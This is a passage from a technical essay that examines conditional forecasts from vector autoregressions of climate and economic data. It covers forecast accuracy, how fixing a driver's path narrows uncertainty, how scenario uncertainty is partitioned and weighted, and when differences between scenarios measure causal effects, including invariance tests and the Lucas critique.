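The model also has an equation that predicts sunspots from past temperature, greenhouse gases and aerosols, although the Earth's climate does not affect the sun. With eight variables and four lags, the equation has 32 lag weights, and the 28 on variables other than sunspots should be exactly zero. The prior pulls these 28 towards zero but does not fix them there.

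Phella and colleagues considered treating sunspots as an outside input, but kept them in the VAR because this seemed to improve its forecasts. That is reasonable for an unconditional forecast, but in a conditional one, imposing a gas path can change the forecast of sunspots, which can then change the forecast of temperature. The paper shows no sunspot forecasts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

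The model could predict sunspots only from their own past, so that greenhouse gases don't affect them, while still using sunspots to predict temperature. Its error for sunspots would also have to be uncorrelated with its errors for the gases. Otherwise, an imposed gas path could still change the sunspot forecast in the first year.

### How accurate were the forecasts for 2016 to 2023?

To test the model, Phella and colleagues made one-year-ahead forecasts for 2016 to 2023 after the fact and compared them with measured temperatures. For the conditional forecasts, they imposed the high gas path. They used two simpler statistical models for comparison:

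- AR(4) predicts temperature only from its own previous four values.
- ARDL, an autoregressive distributed lag model, also uses the other variables in the data set.

They also compared their results with forecasts from physical climate models collected by a World Meteorological Organization centre at the UK Met Office.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| ARDL | 0.0191 | 0.1062 |
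| AR(4) | 0.0201 | 0.1148 |
| VAR, unconditional | 0.0211 | 0.1172 |
| VAR, conditional on the high path | 0.0244 | 0.1314 |
| Physical models, multi-model mean | 0.0301 | 0.1293 |
| Six individual physical models | 0.0286 to 0.0512 | 0.1313 to 0.1950 |

In this test, both versions of the eight-variable VAR had larger errors than the two standard alternatives, ARDL and an AR(4) that uses only past temperatures. The conditional forecast's mean squared error was 28% higher than ARDL's, and imposing the gas path made the VAR less accurate. These results contradict Phella and colleagues' conclusion that their forecasts "perform at least as well as standard reduced-form alternatives".

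The claim that the VAR outperforms a range of physical models has more support. The conditional forecast has a lower mean squared error than the multi-model mean and all six individual models. Its mean absolute error, though, is slightly higher than that of the multi-model mean and almost the same as that of the best individual model. The unconditional VAR beats the physical models on both measures.

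None of these rankings is secure, because each is based on eight forecasts. A single error of 0.3°C adds 0.011 to the mean squared error, about twice the gap between the conditional VAR and ARDL. A large error could easily have occurred in 2023. According to NCEI, that year broke the 2016 temperature record by 0.13 to 0.17°C as the Pacific moved from La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, to a strong El Niño. Phella and colleagues acknowledge that the period is too short for a statistically powerful comparison.

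The test is also weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050. Temperature one year ahead depends mostly on recent temperature and on events such as El Niño, while the gap between the high and low paths in 2050 depends on how much warming the model predicts from decades of changes in greenhouse gases. Also, every one-year-ahead conditional forecast is a first-year forecast, which readers are supposed to disregard.

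## Which uncertainty does a fixed path remove, and which does it leave?

Fixing the driver's path makes the forecast bands narrower, but the path is only one of five reasons why a forecast may turn out wrong:

- The driver may follow a different path.
- Future shocks will hit the other variables. For example, an unusually warm summer melts extra ice whatever CO2 does.
- The data determine the coefficients only approximately.
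- Another reasonable model, with different variables or lags, may give a different forecast.
- The system may change, so that relationships estimated from past data no longer hold.

A fixed path removes the uncertainty about the driver. It also removes some of the uncertainty about shocks to other variables, because these shocks are usually correlated with the driver's. The coefficients of the driver's equation matter less too, since the model no longer has to forecast the driver. All other uncertainty remains, including the rest of the uncertainty about shocks and the uncertainty about the other equations' coefficients.

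### How much does conditioning remove?

The law of total variance splits the variance of an outcome y into two parts:

Var(y) = E[Var(y | path)] + Var(E[y | path])

The variance of an unconditional forecast has two parts. The first is the variance that remains, on average, once the driver's path is known. The second is the variance of the conditional forecast across the paths the driver might take, weighted by their probability under the model. Fixing the path removes the second part. In a Gaussian VAR with known coefficients, the remaining variance is the same for every path, so a very improbable path gives a forecast band as narrow as a likely one.

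In the two-variable example, x is a random walk, y keeps 80% of its previous value and gains 10% of the previous x, and the errors each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.25. Two periods ahead, y has a variance of 1.69. Its covariances with x₁ and x₂ are 0.3 and 0.55, and their weights in the conditional forecast are 0.05 and 0.25. Fixing both x values therefore reduces the variance of y by 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.55 ≈ 0.15, or 9%, to 1.54.

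For longer horizons, it helps to split the error in y into 0.25 times the error in x, plus a remainder that is unrelated to x and has variance 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375. Only the remainders matter once the path is fixed, and their effects fade by a fifth each period. The variance left after h periods is

0.9375 × (1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … + 0.64^(h−1))

which levels off at 0.9375/0.36 = 2.6. Errors in x behave differently because they shift x permanently. An error of 1 raises y by 0.25 at once and by nearly 0.5 in the long run, so each extra period eventually adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance of y, without limit.

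| Periods ahead | Variance of y | Left after fixing x | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.54 | 9% |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.57 | 38% |
| 25 | 7.78 | 2.60 | 67% |
| 50 | 14.03 | 2.60 | 81% |

Fixing the path removes a larger share of the forecast variance at longer horizons, because errors in the driver accumulate while the effects of other shocks die out. At fifty periods it removes 81% of the variance, but the band narrows by 57% because its width depends on the standard deviation, which falls from 3.7 to 1.6. Treating x as an outside input ignores the correlation between the errors, so it removes slightly less of the variance: 3% at two periods and 80% at fifty.

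The remaining shocks matter less for the difference between two scenarios than for either forecast. If x stays at 8 in one scenario and at 10 in another, the long-run forecasts of y are 4 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1.6. The forecast bands overlap heavily, but the difference is exactly 1 if the coefficients are known, because the same shocks affect both scenarios. Uncertain coefficients make the difference uncertain. If the weight of 0.1 on x had a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference of 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the paths were 10 units apart instead of 2, the difference would be 5, with a standard deviation of 1.

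### What do the Arctic bands leave out?

Goulet Coulombe and Göbel explain that their 90% bands cover future shocks and uncertainty about the coefficients, whose effect grows with the horizon. They add that the bands are correct only if the model is. They treat the covariance matrix of the errors as known, so the bands leave out uncertainty about how large and how correlated future shocks will be. They simplified this because it helped them tune the prior, which affected their results more.

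The bands also leave out uncertainty about the choice of model, which shifts the central date by six years. In the eight-variable model, the median path for September ice falls below 1 million square kilometres in 2054, with a band from 2047 to 2065. In the 18-variable model, it does so in 2060, with a band from 2047 to 2069. Other choices mattered less, and adding methane to the smaller model hardly changed its forecasts.

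Forecasts can differ far more between different kinds of model. In *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* (Diebold and Rudebusch, 2019), the average projections of September ice from CMIP5, an earlier generation of climate models, lie well outside a statistical model's 95% intervals. *Climate Models Underestimate the Sensitivity of Arctic Sea Ice to Carbon Emissions* (2023) finds that the relationship between carbon and ice is similar across repeated runs of the same climate model but very different across models. Most of the disagreement between climate models is therefore not due to chance fluctuations in the weather.

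The uncertainty bands from a single VAR do not allow for a change in the system. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel concede that their model could hardly accommodate new nonlinear mechanisms, or relationships that the data do not yet show. They cite research in which nearly all CMIP5 models showed no clear negative relationship between CO2 and sea ice until the second half of the twentieth century. A VAR estimated on data from before then would have missed the relationship.

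### Is CO2 the main source of uncertainty about the ice?

Fixing CO2 markedly narrows the Arctic bands, and Goulet Coulombe and Göbel conclude that CO2 is the "prime source of uncertainty" in their long-run forecast. They limit this claim to their own model, which is important because the variance that conditioning removes depends on both how strongly the ice responds to CO2 and how uncertain the model's own CO2 forecast is. That forecast extends a steady 39-year rise and does not account for climate policy.

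The two-variable example shows how much the driver's equation matters. Suppose that y responds to x exactly as before and that its other shocks are the same size, but that the behaviour of x changes:

| Behaviour of x | Variance removed at 50 periods | Variance left | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, errors half as large | 2.9 | 2.6 | 52% |
| Random walk, original errors | 11.4 | 2.6 | 81% |
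| Random walk, errors twice as large | 45.7 | 2.6 | 95% |
| Returns to 10, closing a tenth of the gap each period | 1.5 | 2.6 | 36% |

The driver x accounts for between about a third and nearly all of the variance of the outcome y, depending on how the model forecasts x. A large reduction in variance from fixing the path of x therefore does not show that y is especially sensitive to x. Some of the variation removed may also be caused by shocks that coincide with those to x, rather than by x itself.

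The Arctic model could overstate or understate the uncertainty in its CO2 forecast. Goulet Coulombe and Göbel expected the estimated system to have at least one explosive root, meaning that the effects of some shocks grow over time. If these effects extend to CO2, small monthly errors could become very large after 500 steps. But steady past growth may lead the model to give too little probability to a path such as RCP2.6. We can't tell which problem is larger from the narrowing of the bands alone.

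Climate models provide an outside check. *Partitioning uncertainty in projections of Arctic sea ice* (Bonan, Lehner and Holland, 2021) uses repeated runs of six models and a larger set of CMIP5 models. For September ice, natural fluctuations account for up to 40–60% of the uncertainty in the next decade. Differences between models are then the largest source, at 60% or more, until the emissions scenario dominates towards the end of the century.

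This supports the claim about CO2 for the end of the century, but not for the 2050s and 2060s, when the Arctic VAR forecasts that the ice will disappear. The choice of model may well matter more in those decades, and a single VAR cannot show this.

### Concentrations hide the carbon cycle

Both climate VARs fix concentrations rather than emissions, so their bands leave out uncertainty about the carbon cycle. A government that limits emissions still faces this uncertainty, because it can't choose how much of them the land and oceans will absorb.

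Bennedsen, Hillebrand and Koopman (2024), in *A Statistical Reduced Complexity Climate Model for Probabilistic Analyses and Projections*, model the whole chain from emissions to temperature. Their starting point is a budget:

change in CO2 in the air = emissions − uptake by land − uptake by oceans

Each uptake, measured relative to its pre-industrial balance, depends on

b × C × exp(−c × T)

where C is the amount of CO2 in the air and T is warming since pre-industrial times. More CO2 increases uptake, partly because it helps plants grow and partly because it pushes more of the gas into the oceans. The exponential term lets warming change the uptake, and a positive c means that warming reduces it. The three economists estimate b and c separately for land and oceans using data from 1959 to 2022, and each uptake also has its own random shocks.

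If a forecaster fixes emissions in this model, the concentration remains uncertain because b, c and the future shocks are uncertain. Warming can also affect the concentration, which then affects warming. Fixing the concentration instead removes both its uncertainty and this feedback from the temperature forecast.

Even when emissions are fixed, uncertainty about how much carbon land and oceans absorb can have a large effect on the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide. Suppose people emit 300 billion tonnes of carbon over 30 years, and land and oceans absorb between 50% and 60% of it. The remaining 120 to 150 billion tonnes would raise the concentration by 56 to 70 ppm, at about 2.13 billion tonnes per ppm. The 14 ppm difference equals nearly six years of growth at the recent rate.

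In the two-variable example, suppose that x is the concentration and that a fixed emissions path leaves the long-run level of x uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2. If this uncertainty is unrelated to the other shocks, it adds 0.5² × 2² = 1 to the long-run variance of y, which rises from 2.6 to 3.6. A forecast labelled "if emissions follow this path" should use the larger variance.

### How do climate scientists divide the uncertainty?

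Climate scientists usually divide projection uncertainty into three parts. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, distinguish:

- internal variability, the natural fluctuations that occur without any change in forcing
- model uncertainty, the different responses of climate models to the same forcing
- scenario uncertainty, which comes from not knowing future emissions

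*Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) still describes this division as a seminal contribution. It overlaps with the five sources of uncertainty in a VAR, but the bands cover different parts of it:

| Source | VAR band, path free | VAR band, path fixed | Climate model division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's path | Included, as the model forecasts it | Removed | Scenario uncertainty |
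| Shocks to other variables | Included | Mostly remains | Internal variability |
| Coefficients | Included | Mostly remains | Mixed into model uncertainty |
| Choice of model | Left out | Left out | Model uncertainty |
| Changes in the system | Left out | Left out | No separate term |

Some climate studies report the opposite selection of uncertainties. *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections depends on global and regional climate models* (2026) compares 31 combinations of global and regional models. The spread of its results reflects the choice of models but not of scenarios, and it partly includes internal variability because each combination was run only once. Such a spread could be as wide as a VAR's scenario band even though the two cover almost entirely different sources of uncertainty.

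Hawkins and Sutton used 15 climate models and three emissions scenarios. They fitted a smooth curve to each simulated temperature series and treated the deviations from it as internal variability. They measured model uncertainty as the variance between the models' curves and scenario uncertainty as the variance between the scenario averages. They added these two variances to the variance of the deviations.

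For global temperature, the scenario contributed little uncertainty for about the first 30 years but later became the largest source. This is because, much as in the two-variable example, the effects of different emissions accumulate while internal variability stays about the same size. At high latitudes, though, model uncertainty made up more than 70% of the variance in temperature forecasts for the fourth decade and was still the largest part in the ninth.

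When a smooth curve is used to estimate the response to emissions, a slow natural fluctuation can be counted as part of that response. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, avoided this problem by using seven climate models, each run 16 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. The average of a model's runs shows its response to emissions, and the spread between runs shows its internal variability. They found that the smooth curve worked well for global averages, where the possible bias was below 20% of the total uncertainty, but that the bias could reach 50% in smaller regions.

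The shares also depend on the set of models and scenarios. Lehner and colleagues calculated them for temperature across the globe in two generations of climate models:

| Decade | Model share, CMIP5 | Model share, CMIP6 | Scenario share, CMIP5 | Scenario share, CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2045–2054 | 26% | 65% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 24% | 45% | 74% | 54% |

The CMIP6 models differ more than the CMIP5 models in how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases. The CMIP5 scenarios also begin in 2006 rather than 2015, so they have nine more years to diverge. As with the Arctic VAR, the main source of uncertainty depends on the set-up and can change without any change in the climate.

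Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that their estimates leave out carbon cycle feedbacks. Their estimate of model uncertainty is therefore too small for a question about emissions, and the VAR bands are too narrow for much the same reason.

### Why is a set of scenarios not a probability distribution?

Scenario uncertainty can't be treated as an ordinary variance because nobody has assigned probabilities to the scenarios. Calculating a variance across them gives each one equal weight by default. In the two-variable example, paths with x at 8 and 10 lead to long-run forecasts of 4 and 5, which have a variance of 0.25. Adding a path with x at 20 and a forecast of 10 raises the variance to 6.9, although the new path adds no information about the future.

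The average across scenarios has the same problem. Lehner and colleagues note that critics faulted an earlier chart by Hawkins and Sutton for making this average look like a best estimate, when it is no more likely than any single scenario. The Arctic VAR has no average date for the loss of the ice, because the ice disappears in 2054, in 2075 or never, depending on the scenario.

A forecaster who has probabilities for the scenarios can put the driver's uncertainty back with the law of total variance, though meaningful probabilities are hard to find. The total variance is the average variance within the scenarios plus the variance between their forecasts, both weighted by probability. Equal probabilities for the three paths above would give 2.6 + 6.9 = 9.5.

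### Weighting scenarios against a reference forecast

Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, choose weights that make a mixture of scenarios resemble a separate statistical forecast, the reference. They apply the method to US growth forecasts by Federal Reserve staff, who publish a baseline and several alternative scenarios. It has four steps:

1. Turn each scenario into a distribution. The staff give only one growth figure per alternative, so the method takes the distribution closest to the baseline's that has this figure as its median.
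2. Add a "backstop", a wide distribution that stands in for risks the scenarios may have missed.
3. Mix the distributions, using weights that add up to 1.
4. Choose the weights that make the mixture hardest to tell apart from the reference.

The first step resembles conditional forecasting, which also revises the original forecast as little as possible, as Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer note. In this step, the revision can be crude. For 2008, median growth was 1.3% in the baseline and −0.4% in a "credit crunch" scenario. To move the median to −0.4%, the method scales up the baseline's small probability of growth below −0.4% until it reaches one half.

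For the last step, imagine that someone draws a number from either the mixture f or the reference p, with equal odds, and that an ideal judge then gives the probability that it came from each. The score is the average probability that the judge gives to the wrong source:

score = ∫ f(y) p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy

It is 0.5 if the two distributions are identical and lower the easier they are to tell apart. Adrian and his co-authors add a small penalty that prevents weights of exactly zero, and they don't let any alternative have more weight than the baseline.

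| Forecast made in | Baseline | Backstop | Largest alternative | Score | Incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 (better exports) | 0.43 | 29% |
| December 2018 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.11 (greater interest rate sensitivity) | 0.48 | 9% |

Incompleteness measures how poorly the combined scenarios cover the reference. In 2007 no scenario included a severe recession, although growth below −1.7% had a 10% chance under the reference. The credit crunch scenario got a weight of only 0.08. The three equal weights of 0.27 probably reflect the rule that no scenario may outweigh the baseline, rather than a finding that the three were equally likely.

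The weights also depend on the reference forecast. For the 2018 forecasts, Adrian and colleagues tried a second reference, based on the Federal Reserve Board's estimates of risk instead of the New York Fed's. The baseline's weight rose from 0.64 to 0.89, and the weight of a financial recession fell from 0.04 to 0.01. The weights measure how useful each scenario is for reproducing the chosen forecast, so they are only as reliable as that forecast.

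For greenhouse gas scenarios, the reference is hard to choose. If it were the Arctic VAR's own forecast, RCP2.6 would probably get very little weight because it departs so far from past behaviour. That weight would not measure how likely governments are to bring the path about. A reference based on current policies and energy costs could give quite different weights.

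## When does the difference between two scenarios measure the effect of emissions?

The difference between two scenarios measures the effect of emissions only if the model estimates that effect correctly and its equations still hold when people deliberately change emissions. A good fit to past data guarantees neither. Hendry and Pretis work out the conditions for a simple model and show that testing whether two scenarios differ significantly adds little to testing the model's coefficients.

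### Why shocks and starting values cancel

Their simplest model has one driver, x, and one outcome, y:

y(t) = β₀ + β₁ x(t) + λ y(t−1) + ε(t)

Here β₁ is the effect of the driver, λ is the share of y that carries over to the next period, and ε is the error. Forecasters don't know the coefficients, so they use estimates, which carry a hat below. Suppose that the last observation of the outcome is y(T), and that the scenario raises x by δ from the next period onwards. The forecasts for that period are

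baseline: β̂₀ + β̂₁ x + λ̂ y(T)

scenario: β̂₀ + β̂₁ (x + δ) + λ̂ y(T)

and the difference between them is β̂₁ δ. The constant, the baseline value of x and the starting value y(T) appear in both forecasts, so they cancel. The future error cancels too, because the same shock would hit y on either path. Even a badly measured starting value does no harm.

In each later period, a share λ̂ of the previous difference carries over and the driver adds another β̂₁ δ. After n periods the difference is

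β̂₁ δ (1 + λ̂ + λ̂² + … + λ̂^(n−1))

Other influences on y also cancel if they are the same in both futures and unrelated to x, even if the model leaves them out. A volcanic eruption cools the planet whether CO2 is high or low, so a model that can't predict eruptions can still get the scenario difference right.

Hendry and Pretis illustrate this with simulated data in which β₁ is 0.5, λ is 0.3 and the errors have variance 1. Raising x by 2 raises y by 1 at first and by 1.43 in the long run. A 95% band around the baseline forecast extends about 2 units in each direction, so the scenario's central path stays inside it. Yet the estimated difference is a smooth line that is always above zero and close to the true difference.

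The same cancellation occurs in a VAR with fixed coefficients. The conditional forecast for a path r is m + K (r − R m), where m is the unconditional forecast and contains the starting values. Subtracting the forecast for path r₂ from the forecast for path r₁ cancels m and leaves K (r₁ − r₂). K still depends on the correlations among the forecast errors, so the difference can include the effects of shocks that usually accompany a change in the driver.

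### What can a significance test show?

To test whether a difference is statistically significant, researchers usually divide it by its standard error. The result is called a t-statistic, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as significant at the 5% level. For the first period,

t = β̂₁ δ / (SE(β̂₁) δ) = β̂₁ / SE(β̂₁)

The size of the change in CO2 cancels, leaving the t-statistic of β̂₁. If β̂₁ is significant, any cut in CO2, whether 1 ppm or 100 ppm, leads to a significant difference in temperature, and if it isn't, no cut does. The test on the scenarios therefore repeats a test the researcher could have done before choosing any scenario.

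Hendry and Pretis conclude that this is also true several periods ahead. That is right about the hypothesis, since the true difference is zero only if β₁ is zero. But their variance formula implies that the t-statistic equals the coefficient's only in the first period. After that, uncertainty about λ also matters, and if the estimation errors in β̂₁ and λ̂ are uncorrelated, the t-statistic falls towards a long-run value given by

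1/t² = 1/t₁² + (SE(λ̂) / (1 − λ))²

where t₁ is its value in the first period. For example, let β̂₁ be 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02, and λ̂ be 0.8 with a standard error of 0.05:

| Periods after the change | Difference if x falls by 2 | Difference if x falls by 10 | Size of t-statistic in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −1.00 | 5.0 |
| 5 | −0.67 | −3.36 | 4.5 |
| 10 | −0.89 | −4.46 | 3.8 |
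| Long run | −1.00 | −5.00 | 3.1 |

In trending data, the two estimation errors are often correlated, and the t-statistic can then rise with the horizon instead. In either case, the size of the change cancels out of the t-statistic.

As long as λ is between −1 and 1, the sum that multiplies β₁ δ is positive, so in every simulation of the coefficients the difference between the two paths has the same sign at all horizons. If 90% of the simulated values of β₁ are positive, 90% of the simulated differences have the same sign as δ in the first year and in the fiftieth. A band for the difference therefore excludes zero at every horizon or at none, so there is no year in which the two paths "become significantly different".

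A VAR can produce such a year because it combines many coefficients, whose effects may have opposite signs at first. The global temperature model's date of 2047, for instance, follows a jump in the wrong direction in the first year. But if the gap between two exact paths doubled in every year, the difference between the forecasts and its standard error would both double, and the date would stay the same. Such a date therefore can't show how quickly a larger cut would take effect.

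The date can't be read as the year when measurements could reveal which path the world had followed, because the world follows only one path and its shocks don't cancel. How well measurements could reveal the path depends heavily on the size of the cut. In the two-variable example, a permanent gap of 2 in x eventually changes y by less than one standard deviation, but a gap of 10 changes it by about three.

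The size of the change in the driver also stops cancelling if that change is uncertain. Suppose that x falls by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that β̂₁ is again 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02. The first-period difference is still −0.2, but it is only 1.8 standard deviations from zero instead of 5. A comparison of scenarios with ranges for CO2 can therefore look insignificant even if the effect of CO2 is well established.

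Whether the difference between two scenarios is statistically significant depends on the coefficients' standard errors, as a recent dispute in climate economics shows. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz reported in 2024 that economic outcomes under high and low emissions would diverge after the middle of the century. *Matters Arising* (2025) finds that the study underestimated its uncertainty because data from regions within the same country are strongly correlated. If neighbouring regions share the same shocks, adding more regions provides little new evidence. Correcting for this correlation makes the results statistically insignificant, even though the emissions paths are the same. The journal later retracted the 2024 study, a decision that Pielke discusses in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*.

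### How do the other variables respond?

A significant difference can still be wrong if the model misjudges how other variables respond to the driver. Suppose that y also depends on a third variable, z, which has tended to move with x:

y(t) = β₀ + β₁ x(t) + β₂ z(t) + λ y(t−1) + ε(t)

z(t) = π₀ + π₁ x(t) + u(t)

Hendry and Pretis compare two models. The full model includes z, and the forecaster changes x by δ while holding z fixed, so the forecasts differ by β₁ δ. The short model leaves out z. Because x and z moved together in the past, its coefficient on x also includes the effect of z, and the forecasts differ by (β₁ + β₂ π₁) δ.

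To put numbers on this, let β₁ be 0.1, β₂ be 0.5, π₀ be zero and π₁ be 0.4. With x at 10, z is on average 4. A scenario then cuts x by 2. The full model forecasts a change in y of 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2, and the short model forecasts (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) × (−2) = −0.6. Which of them is right depends on what z does:

| What happens when x falls by 2 | True change in y | Full model, z held fixed | Short model, without z |
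|---|---|---|---|
| z does not respond | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| z responds as in the past | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| The link between x and z changes | −0.3 or −1.8, for example | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| The effect of x on y also changes | −1.0, for example | −0.2 | −0.6 |

If z doesn't respond, the full model is right. This happens when something else moved both x and z in the past. The short model's forecast is then off by β₂ π₁ δ = −0.4, which is omitted-variable bias.

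If x causes z to change and keeps doing so in the same way, z falls by 0.8 and lowers y by a further 0.4. The short model now forecasts the change in y correctly, even though its equation omits z. The full model misses the further fall because it measures a partial effect, with z fixed, while the true change is a total effect. Its forecast minus the true change is −β₂ π₁ δ, or +0.4. (Hendry and Pretis print this error with the opposite sign, and their summary table gives β₂ π₁ δ as the full model's forecast where it should give β₁ δ.)

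Neither model is reliable if a deliberate cut in x changes the past relationship between x and z. Suppose x is cut from 10 to 8 and π₁ drops from 0.4 to 0.1. If π₀ rises so that z would still be 4 with x at 10, z falls only to 3.8 and y changes by −0.3. If π₀ stays at zero, z falls from 4 to 0.8 and y changes by −1.8. The starting level of x no longer cancels, so the true difference depends on it.

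The effect of x on y can change as well. If β₁ drops from 0.1 to 0.05 and everything else stays the same, the direct contribution of x falls from 0.1 × 10 = 1 to 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. In total, y falls by 1.0, including the 0.4 that comes through z.

A conditional forecast from a VAR lets the other variables respond as they did in the past. It therefore captures the total effect if those responses are causal and stable, but overstates or understates it if z merely happened to move with x. The Arctic forecasts that hold ice thickness and albedo fixed are closer to the partial effect. They are useful for studying feedbacks, but estimating the effect of a CO2 path on the ice requires the ordinary forecasts, which let both variables respond.

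The link between aerosols and CO2 can easily change. Burning coal releases both CO2 and sulphur dioxide (SO2), which forms aerosols that cool the planet. Closing a coal plant reduces both gases, but fitting it with a filter removes only the SO2. How aerosols will change along a low-CO2 path therefore depends on which measures governments use. The global temperature model forecasts aerosols from their past relationships with the other variables, so its scenario difference includes the effect of the mix of coal closures and filters in the historical record.

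### How to test for invariance

A relationship is invariant if it stays the same when the driver changes deliberately. Nobody can observe this in advance, but Hendry and Pretis describe a way to check whether the relationship between x and z survived earlier abrupt changes in x:

1. Model x, adding an indicator variable for every date at which it could have shifted, and keep only the indicators that are statistically significant. Step indicators represent lasting shifts and impulse indicators represent single unusual years.
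2. Add the indicators that remain to an equation that predicts z from x.
3. Test whether they improve the prediction of z. If the link is invariant, a shift in x affects z only through x itself, so the indicators should add nothing.

The first step has about as many indicators as observations, too many to estimate at once. In its simplest form, the procedure tests half the indicators, then the other half, and then combines the significant ones from both.

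Hendry and Pretis first apply the test to the UK wage share, the part of national income that goes to wages. They use annual data from 1861 to 2006 and ask what would have happened from 2007 to 2014 if unemployment had been two percentage points lower each year. The full model predicts the logarithm of the wage share from its previous value, unemployment and inflation, and the short model leaves out inflation.

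The coefficient on unemployment is −0.11 in the full model and −0.18 in the short one, with a standard error of 0.06 in both. Because 83% of each year's wage share carries over to the next, these coefficients imply that lower unemployment would raise the wage share after eight years by about 1.0% in the full model and 1.6% in the short one. The first-year difference would be significant at the 5% level in the short model but not in the full one, whatever the size of the change in unemployment.

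The short model is useful only if inflation responds to unemployment in a stable way, and the test strongly rejects this. It finds lasting shifts in unemployment around 1920, 1929, 1938 and 1977, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Three of the four also changed the relationship between unemployment and inflation, and the four together are significant at the 0.1% level. Hendry and Pretis present this application as a case in which the scenario leaves the other explanatory variable, inflation, unaffected, but a relationship that changes over time fits the third row of the table above better. A more detailed wage model that passes tests of invariance gives a much larger difference between the scenarios than either simple model.

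The second application concerns farm output in Indonesia from 1962 to 2012. The scenario increases temperature variability by two standard deviations, or 0.23. The full model, which includes rainfall, forecasts that agricultural growth would fall by 1.7 percentage points a year, while the short model forecasts a fall of 2.6 points.

Rainfall accounts for the gap between the two estimates. In the past, an increase of 0.23 in temperature variability went with a fall of about 3.6 in the rainfall measure, and each unit of rainfall added 0.25 percentage points to growth. The indirect effect through rainfall is therefore −0.9 points, and adding it to the full model's −1.7 gives −2.6. The test detects unusual temperature variability in 1963, 1982, 1994 and 1997, but no sign that the link with rainfall changed in those years (p = 0.41). Hendry and Pretis therefore prefer the larger estimate, −2.6.

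The test can't show that temperature variability causes the change in rainfall. An El Niño developed in all four of those years, and El Niño often brings drought to Indonesia. If it also makes temperatures more variable, the two variables could have a stable relationship without either affecting the other. An increase in variability from another cause would not change rainfall, and −1.7 would be the better estimate. With 51 observations and four unusual years, failing to reject invariance is also fairly weak evidence that the link is stable.

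### The Lucas critique and its replies

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a reason to expect invariance to fail when governments change economic policy. People base their decisions partly on what they expect policymakers to do, so coefficients estimated under one policy partly reflect expectations about that policy. For example, a firm that expects the central bank to reverse any burst of inflation has little reason to raise its prices in advance. If the bank stops reversing inflation, the firm changes how it sets prices, and the old coefficients no longer predict them.

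Hendry and Pretis simulate an extreme case in which people respond to an intervention so strongly that they cancel it out. Although the intervention has no effect, the estimated model still forecasts a clear difference between the scenarios.

Leeper and Zha (2003) reply in *Modest policy interventions* that many policy changes are too small to alter people's expectations. In their theoretical model, the money supply grows slowly under one policy regime and quickly under another, and the public has to infer from the data which regime is in force. A change in policy has a direct effect, which a linear model like a VAR captures, and an expectations effect, which arises if people begin to suspect that the regime has changed.

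To judge whether a policy change is "modest", Leeper and Zha divide its direct effect by the standard deviation of the effects that ordinary policy shocks have over the same horizon. Values near or above 2 mean the VAR may miss an important expectations effect. The statistic resembles the implausibility index of Doan and colleagues, but it measures the effect on a particular outcome instead of the size of the shocks.

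Four of their simulations show both effects on output after four years, measured in standard deviations of the direct effect. In the first three, money grows by about 3% a year in the slow regime and 13% in the fast one. In the fourth, the rates are 6.4% and 9.4%.

| Policy shocks | Regimes | Direct effect | Expectations effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ s.d. a month for 48 months | Far apart | 3.45 | −3.50 |
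| ⅓ s.d. a month for 48 months | Far apart | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 s.d. a month for 4 months | Far apart | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| ⅔ s.d. a month for 48 months | Closer together | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The shocks in the first and third policies add up to the same total, but the linear model fails only for the first. After 48 months of small shocks, people put the probability of the slow regime at 4%, down from 98%, and the expectations effect cancels the whole direct effect on output. The large shocks also change people's beliefs, but only briefly. A linear model is therefore more likely to be wrong about a small, persistent change than about a large, short one. The last row shows that the statistic can give a false alarm, because a change of regime has little effect if the regimes are similar.

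The usual VAR method produces a policy path with a new surprise each period, so people in the model keep expecting the old policy. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, instead combine several shocks at the start, including news about future policy. They choose the combination so that the new policy holds in every period and people expect it to hold. For a policy that matters for two periods, they need one immediate shock and one piece of news about the next period.

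They prove that this gives the right answer under two conditions. First, the economy must be approximately linear. Second, policy must affect people only through the current and expected path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate, so it must not matter whether that path comes from a rule or from departures from one.

The method needs T different policy shocks with known effects for an arbitrary path of T periods. McKay and Wolf have two, one that moves interest rates briefly and one that moves them gradually, and they look for the combination that comes closest to the desired policy. This works well for four of the five monetary policies they try, but not for a fixed interest rate.

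The best policy calculated from a model can depend on whether people expect the policy. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) calculate the best path for US interest rates over eight quarters from the start of 2006, first as a series of surprises and then as an announcement. When the calculation ignores uncertainty about the estimated effects, the two methods give paths that differ in shape and sign. The first method also requires large surprises for several quarters in a row, and it is hard to believe that people would keep being surprised.

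### Does the climate react like an economy?

A given concentration of CO2 traps the same amount of heat whether governments planned it decades ahead or reached it by accident. The expectations problem that McKay and Wolf solve therefore doesn't arise between the concentration of CO2 and the physical climate, and a climate VAR doesn't need news shocks to model that link.

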